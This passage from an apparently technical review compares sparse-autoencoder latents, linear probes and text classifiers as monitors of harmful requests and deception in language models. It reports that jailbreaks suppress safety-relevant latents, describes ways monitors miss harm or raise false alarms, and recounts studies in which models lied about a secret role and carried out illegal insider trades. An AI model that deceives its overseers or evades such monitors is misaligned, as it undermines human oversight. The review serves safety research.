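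Both monitors caught every case. The latent's false-alarm rate was 1% on familiar sentences, 3% with new places and objects, and 4% with a new sentence structure. The handwritten rule had no false alarms, so requiring both monitors to agree removed the latent's errors. Accepting an alarm from either was no better than using the latent alone, because the latent missed no cases. Munigety concludes that accepting an alarm from either monitor helps when they miss different cases, and requiring both to agree helps when they have different false alarms. But the handwritten rule was tuned to these types of sentence and would do worse on ordinary text.

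Munigety then assumed that the rule failed 5% of the time and calculated the expected cost per query,

$$\text{cost} = q\,(1 - \text{recall})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1 - q)\,(\text{false-alarm rate})\,c_{\text{alarm}},$$

where $q$ is the share of queries with an error. With $q$ at 2%, a miss costing \$50 and a false alarm costing \$0.42, the latent alone was cheapest. When $q$ was 20%, "or" was cheapest.

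The paper also states that "and" is better when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, but this conflicts with its own formula. Requiring agreement can never catch more cases than one of the monitors does alone at the same threshold, so costly misses favour "or". In the invented fraud example, adding the children is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 32 times as much as a false alarm. Munigety assumes a ratio of 119.

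Under absorption, it makes more sense to require two different parents to be active, such as fraud and computer crime, than to require a parent and its child. The fraud latent is inactive on texts that activate its child, the phishing latent. If each parent has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their results are independent, requiring both lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also lowers recall to 64%.

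### When an inactive parent silences its children

A flat monitor's reports are contradictory if it reports phishing but not fraud. The parent alarm resolves this by raising the fraud score. Another solution is to lower the phishing score. Valentini reviews methods that do this by setting every descendant to zero when the parent seems absent. In the invented example, this rule would return recall to 80%, which removes the whole gain. H-SAE and Tree SAE build a similar rule into the autoencoder.

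Notaro and colleagues compared both approaches on a biological task, predicting which abnormalities are associated with a gene. They trained a separate classifier for each of 2,445 categories and tested the predictions on 608 genes that had no recorded abnormalities when the training data was collected. One method capped each child's score at its parents' lowest score. The weighted method first passed evidence up from the children, then applied the same cap.

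| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Parents cap children | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Weighted sum, then cap | 0.351 | 0.420 | 0.383 |

Capping reduced recall slightly and improved precision. The weighted method had the best recall of the three, but the gain over separate classifiers was small. Notaro and colleagues prove that, for one way of selecting the children, passing evidence upwards never gives lower recall than capping alone, but they have no such guarantee for precision. These classifiers were not known to turn off a parent when its child was present, as happens with absorption, so capping could do much more damage when applied to latents affected by absorption.

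Removing contradictions doesn't make predictions correct. In an example from *Integration of relational and hierarchical network information for protein function prediction*, a parent scores 0.7 and its child scores 0.5. These scores are consistent, but the child is a false alarm.

### Wrong links and missing latents

One wrong link can cause more false alarms than many correct ones. If a developer links a gift-card latent to fraud and it is active on 2% of harmless requests, it causes about as many false alarms as twenty child latents that are each active on 0.1%. A weighted sum limits the damage because one child can raise the parent's score only part of the way. In a monitor that reports the most specific level, a wrong link can instead mislabel a case and send it to the wrong reviewer.

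A link can also lead to a latent that never activates on the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched latents to known features by the similarity of their directions. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched latents were never active when their feature appeared alone. A developer who relied only on direction might think these latents would detect their features.

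Even a correctly linked child latent can be active on harmless text. For example, a phishing latent can be active on a company's security training. Sometimes a sentence's meaning also depends on what follows it. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labelled sentences in which models reasoned about harmful requests. A warning that an activity is illegal could be real caution if the model then refused, or an empty disclaimer if it went on to help. A latent that responds to such warnings can't distinguish the two cases by itself.

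Some harms will have no suitable latent. A general fraud latent may still catch a new scam, but if it doesn't, adding more children for old scams won't help. Attackers may also be able to turn off several latents at once. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, often suppress latents that the original harmful request activates. If a jailbreak suppresses the parent and all its children, no rule for combining them will recover the signal.

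### Why a linear probe may be enough

A linear probe for fraud doesn't depend on latents, so it could avoid most of these problems. In the earlier example, a probe along $p$ gives both ordinary fraud ($p$) and phishing ($p + c$) a score of 1, so the monitor doesn't need a hierarchy that lists phishing as a type of fraud. The probe also needs only one threshold instead of 51.

A weighted sum of latents can reproduce this score. If the phishing latent has absorbed the fraud direction, its strength is 1.41, and a weight of 0.71 gives $1.41 \times 0.71 \approx 1$. But this only reconstructs a score that the probe measures directly.

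The standard test for absorption, which *AbsTopK* (2025) also uses, counts only cases that a linear probe classifies correctly. If the 150 recovered inputs in the invented example were all absorbed by this test, the probe would catch them without any links, although it might miss other inputs or raise more false alarms.

A single probe works less well if the specific harms have little in common. Suppose 11 kinds of harm had activations of length 1, all at right angles to one another. A probe along their average direction would give each kind a score of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30, while a separate probe for each kind would score its own kind at 1. Combining separate detectors with "or" could then help, but the detectors could be probes instead of latents if labelled examples were available. Shah and colleagues found a large shared component among harm probes, which suggests that real harms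 are not this separate.

### What the hierarchy could still add

A developer could use a probe to flag possible harm and use the hierarchy only to describe what the probe flagged. Child latents then can't add false alarms, and a wrong link in the hierarchy can make the description wrong but can't cause the monitor to miss harm.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, built a monitor with a similar division of labour to stop models from revealing private information. The monitor reads the model's activations as the model writes each token. A general classifier estimates the probability of harm, and the monitor interrupts the reply if the average over several tokens is too high. A more specific classifier identifies the type of leak, which can determine how the model should repair its reply. A developer could use the same approach for triage, sending suspected phishing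 to a fraud team and suspected malware to security engineers.

Specific labels may often be wrong. Kakkar and colleagues found that existing monitors became much less accurate as the categories became finer, although training on the new labels helped considerably. A monitor could limit these errors by using a general label when the evidence for a specific one is weak. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports that explaining a model's behaviour from individual latents remains difficult, so a reviewer should treat "fraud, probably phishing" as a lead to check.

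The hierarchy could also help find new subtypes. If the fraud probe flags a text but no known child is active, the alarm may be false, or the text may be a type of scam that nobody has listed. Reviewers could collect these cases and look for other latents that are active in many of them. Munigety's experiment shows a simple version of this. When the sentences contained new names, none of the ten latents chosen for the original names was the most active. Instead, three other latents were the most active, including one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The autoencoder already contained these latents, but there was no reason to select them for the original names.

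## How well monitors of internal features detect harm

No published study appears to have compared a hierarchy-aware monitor with a flat feature list on harmful behaviour. The closest is *LLM Forensics* (2026), which looks for latents that respond to a backdoor, a planted trigger phrase linked to French or German. It uses both standard and Matryoshka autoencoders, but only to check whether the same patterns appear in both. The evidence on whether a hierarchy would improve detection is therefore indirect. Much of it comes from comparisons of latents with linear probes, in which the probes have usually performed better.

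### Latents against probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They read the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that use the raw activation, including an ordinary linear probe.

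Reporting the best test score from many autoencoders will make latents look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each task on validation data and only then measured its AUC on the test data. With plenty of training data, this procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC was slightly lower than when latents were excluded. Latents also brought no average benefit when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to help more in these conditions.

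Latents also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the classifier had to recognise the phrase "living room" in English and then in French. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. The latent looked general but covered only the English phrase. Linking it to latents for other languages might have helped, if the autoencoder had any.

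An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for latents when the classifier used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. Latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token, and on 19.6% when the latents could use the whole text, which gave them more text than the baselines had. When the researchers added a probe to the baselines that learns which tokens of the raw activations to weight most heavily, latents won on only 8.7% of tasks.

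The same paper also compares eight autoencoder designs on Gemma 2 2B, including the Matryoshka design. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption, so we might have expected a clear improvement if absorption were the main problem. However, a classifier with 16 latents can include the child latents that absorbed the parent's direction, which may hide the benefit of a better parent latent. These experiments don't test links between latents, and few of the 113 tasks concern harm.

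### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on harmful requests in 2025, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and task changes that did not appear in training.

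The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on shifted ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Combinations of five or more latents closed most of the gap and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they remained worse than the probe on shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the probe to do worse there, because a probe with thousands of weights has more opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

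They then trained a linear probe on the activations that the autoencoder had reconstructed. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information that makes the probe robust. This matters for hierarchies, because links between latents can't restore information that the latents have lost. (A linear probe on the reconstruction is one kind of weighted sum of latents, so a different combination might recover part of the difference.)

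Smith and colleagues could not say why the latents fell short. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoder may lack some of the right latents or have learned distorted versions of them. The latents did help the probe succeed, however. One of the best at separating the two collections responded to question marks, which revealed that only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before training the probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

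### Later results from OpenAI and on lies

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about latents. The OpenAI study used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents. Its tasks included detecting harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled. Classifiers that used the highest strength of each of roughly 1,000 latents in a passage outperformed probes on raw activations.

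The choice of baseline may explain part of this result. The raw probes that Tillman and Mossing describe used either the last token or the highest value of each entry across the passage, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the second approach works poorly. The autoencoder was also much larger than most of those in other comparisons, which may have contributed. When more computation was available, Tillman and Mossing preferred a third method. They added a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a probe on the activations that followed.

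*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that latents and raw activations detected lies about equally well in Gemma 2 27B. The kind of lie affected detection more than the choice between the two. The table shows AUCs for raw activations in Mistral Small 3.1, about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The middle column is for an ordinary linear probe with separate training data. The last column is for a probe that was trained on the same kind of lie and reads the activation after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

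| Lie | Separate training data | Same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human, or a similar false identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means the probe usually gave honest replies a higher deception score than lies. The high figures on the right show that the model's activations can contain information that distinguishes lies from honest replies even when a general probe fails to detect it, although the follow-up question may have made it easier to detect. It therefore seems that several specific detectors could outperform one general detector of deception. But each detector needs either labelled examples of its own kind of lie or a suitable latent, and the latents offered no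 advantage in this study.

### Why equal false-alarm rates change the verdict

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content. These scores don't show whether the probes would catch anything that the model would not already refuse.

Mishra and colleagues' comparison at a matched false-alarm rate used 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. Some were harmful requests written in slang or placed inside persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. Others were harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as one for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

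One of the monitors was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues had proposed in their work on harmfulness and refusal. It uses activations, not autoencoder latents, and measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless requests. At its published threshold, one version caught 74% of harmful requests inside jailbreaks, far more than the models refused. But it also flagged 65% of harmless requests in the same wrappers, while the models refused about 4% of those. When the researchers set the threshold to match the models' false alarm rate on the whole collection, Latent Guard caught only 23% of harmful prompts.

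The table compares other detectors at that matched rate. All the detectors learned from the same 4,000 examples except Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained separately as a safety classifier. The monitors that use activations read them at the end of the user's instruction.

| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 32% |
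| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusal | | | 32% |

The probes did no better than similar classifiers that never saw the model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set.

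Monitors that read the activation just before the reply did better. There, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful prompts across models, while the models themselves refused a median of 32%. Compared model by model, the median gain was 7 percentage points. But the activation at this point may already reflect whether the model will refuse, so the monitor might only be detecting that.

To find out, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which model A's monitor predicts A's refusals on the prompts where A and B disagree, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B's monitor. Their measure is

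$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If both monitors gave each prompt the same score, $\Pi$ would be 0, because any success at predicting A's refusals would be an equal failure at predicting B's. A positive value means each monitor's scores follow its own model's refusals. On a separate set of prompts, $\Pi$ was 0.04 for Latent Guard at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. It was 0.45 for the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

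This pattern held for all 38 monitors tested. On the reworded prompts, monitors with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than refusal did, while those with $\Pi$ below about 0.18 caught at most 3 points more. More training on harm didn't help. When the linear probe was applied just before the reply, its gain over refusal fell from 8 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000.

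The gain is partly an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for standard refusal phrases, so they counted refusals worded differently as answers. In an audit of 135 replies that this method counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. The model fully complied with some of the prompts that the monitor caught, but it's unclear how many.

The result also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers used to set the false-alarm rate. When they set the threshold using only harmless prompts that sound alarming, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction also flagged 59% of harmless requests inside jailbreaks. A developer who tested the probe only on alarming-sounding prompts would miss these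 false alarms and think it works very well.

Smith and colleagues found a nearly perfect probe for much the same task. Mishra and colleagues also found nearly perfect scores on prompts like those used in training, with AUCs of at least 0.998, so the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from how hard the new prompts were. A good result for a hierarchy-aware monitor on one collection of prompts would therefore prove little without a strong text classifier, the model's own refusals and several kinds of harmless prompt for comparison.

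### A harm score across layers

A monitor can also combine evidence from many layers instead of many latents. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector called HERALD that works this way. In each layer $l$, linear discriminant analysis finds a direction $v_l$ that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The score for a new prompt is the cosine between this direction and the activation $h_l$ of its last token:

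$$p_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|h_l\|\,\|v_l\|}.$$

The score tends to rise through the layers for harmful prompts, while it stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. HERALD summarises this pattern with seven numbers, including the final score, the total rise, the share of steps that go up and the first layer where the score passes a threshold. A very small neural network then classifies the prompt from these numbers. The method needs prompts labelled harmful or harmless but no list of features, so absorption cannot affect it.

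On eight collections of prompts, HERALD's average F1 was between 84.7 and 89.3, depending on the model whose activations it read. On every model, it beat two simpler methods that also use activations. The paper reports an average of 87.8 for the best separate safety classifier, but that classifier's eight listed scores average 90.3, which is higher than any version of HERALD. On jailbreaks, only the version for OLMo 2 7B beat all the classifiers, with an F1 of 98.4 against their highest score of 96.9.

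Other tests on OLMo 2 7B show how much each part contributes.

| Version of HERALD | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 79.9 |
| Final layer's score only | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 88.5 |
| All layers | 89.3 |

Tracking the score across layers therefore scores about one point higher than using the best single layer. Random directions have nothing to do with harm, yet they also score high, so much of the performance must come from general differences between the two sets of prompts. The paper also reports F1 without comparing false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether HERALD would do better than the models' refusals in a test like that of Mishra and colleagues.

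### Deception latents that stayed inactive

A flat feature list for deception might start with latents that have "deception" in their labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such latents in a game where a model secretly plays the leader of the Fascists. The other players ask which party it belongs to before they vote, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

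The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and it might have been active on honest replies too, because secrecy is a theme of the whole game. The paper gives no activation rates and describes its findings as preliminary.

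Adjusting more than 100 latents related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B almost never stopped the model from lying. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because turning down a latent that is already inactive during a lie changes nothing, whatever the reason for its inactivity. Turning down three latents at once did occasionally prevent a lie, but it made the text much less coherent. Strengthening a latent for people falling for trickery could also make the model lie when it otherwise would not.

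The latents could be inactive because of absorption, where a more specific latent, perhaps one for bluffing in games, has taken over the deception direction. The labels could also be wrong or misleading. A latent that is active on stories about betrayal may have nothing to do with whether the model itself is lying. Or the autoencoder may have no latent for this kind of lie, either because training didn't produce one or because the model doesn't represent this kind of lie as a direction.

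A test could compare identical statements made in different roles. "I am a Liberal" is a lie when the model's role is Fascist and true when its role is Liberal. The test should also include honest and dishonest claims to be a Fascist, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting only the role or only the words. Researchers would train two linear probes to separate lies from true statements, one on the activations and one on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and check both on new games. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

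| Explanation | Probe on activations | Probe on reconstructions | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Works | Works | The deception latent is active on most other lies, and a more specific latent carries its direction in the game |
| Misleading label | Works | Works | The deception latent misses most lies, but a latent with another label detects them |
| No latent for it | Works | Fails | None detects the lies |
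| No such direction in the model | Fails | Fails | None detects the lies |

Real results might be less clear, for example if many latents each carried a small part of the direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the standard test for absorption, which covers only part of this. The test could also count a mislabelled latent as absorbed, so its result is weak evidence of absorption unless the main latent detects other lies.

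DeLeeuw and colleagues did not run these tests, but misleading labels seem the most likely explanation. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared activations under instructions to be truthful and to deceive, and picked out the latents that differed most, some of which were active almost exclusively under one type of instruction. So latents related to deception exist, and a search based on examples can find ones that a search based on labels might miss. However, these latents may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie, and Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception are only partly similar.

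DeLeeuw and colleagues also ignored the labels in a second experiment, on 149 prompts about insider trading. Latents showed different patterns when Llama carried out the illegal trade than when it refused. The most useful latents included ones for securities regulation and for code that executes trades. These latents may have detected that a reply contained a trade, which a text monitor could also detect, rather than that the model was doing something wrong.

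### Monitors that developers use

The internal monitors that developers have described for their own products are mostly probes, often combined with classifiers that read text. Kramár and colleagues' work on probes informed the monitors that Google runs on Gemini. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a similar approach at Anthropic, where researchers trained classifiers on written rules about what the model may discuss. They later built a version for production that runs several classifiers in series and combines them with linear probes. According to the paper, probes are practical because they take little compute to retrain and are easy to add to a model that keeps changing.

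Probes may not always need retraining when a model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on a base model ranked requests about equally well on two later versions of it, even though the direction for harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The probe's threshold still needs to be checked on new data.

Recent probe designs also deal with long conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares several, most of which need the whole exchange before they can classify it. The design by Kramár and colleagues instead computes a weighted average within short windows of text and uses the highest result. Another 2026 design, by Cunningham and colleagues, also works without the full exchange. Such a monitor could flag harm while the model is still writing.

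There is less evidence of latents in commercial use. Goodfire, the company whose autoencoders DeLeeuw and colleagues used for Llama, describes using probes on latents to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire argues that most comparisons underestimate latents because they use clean labels and test data that closely resembles the training data. This concern is reasonable for benchmarks in general, but latents gained no advantage when Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels. Latents also gained no advantage when that group and Smith and colleagues tested them on data that differed from the training data.
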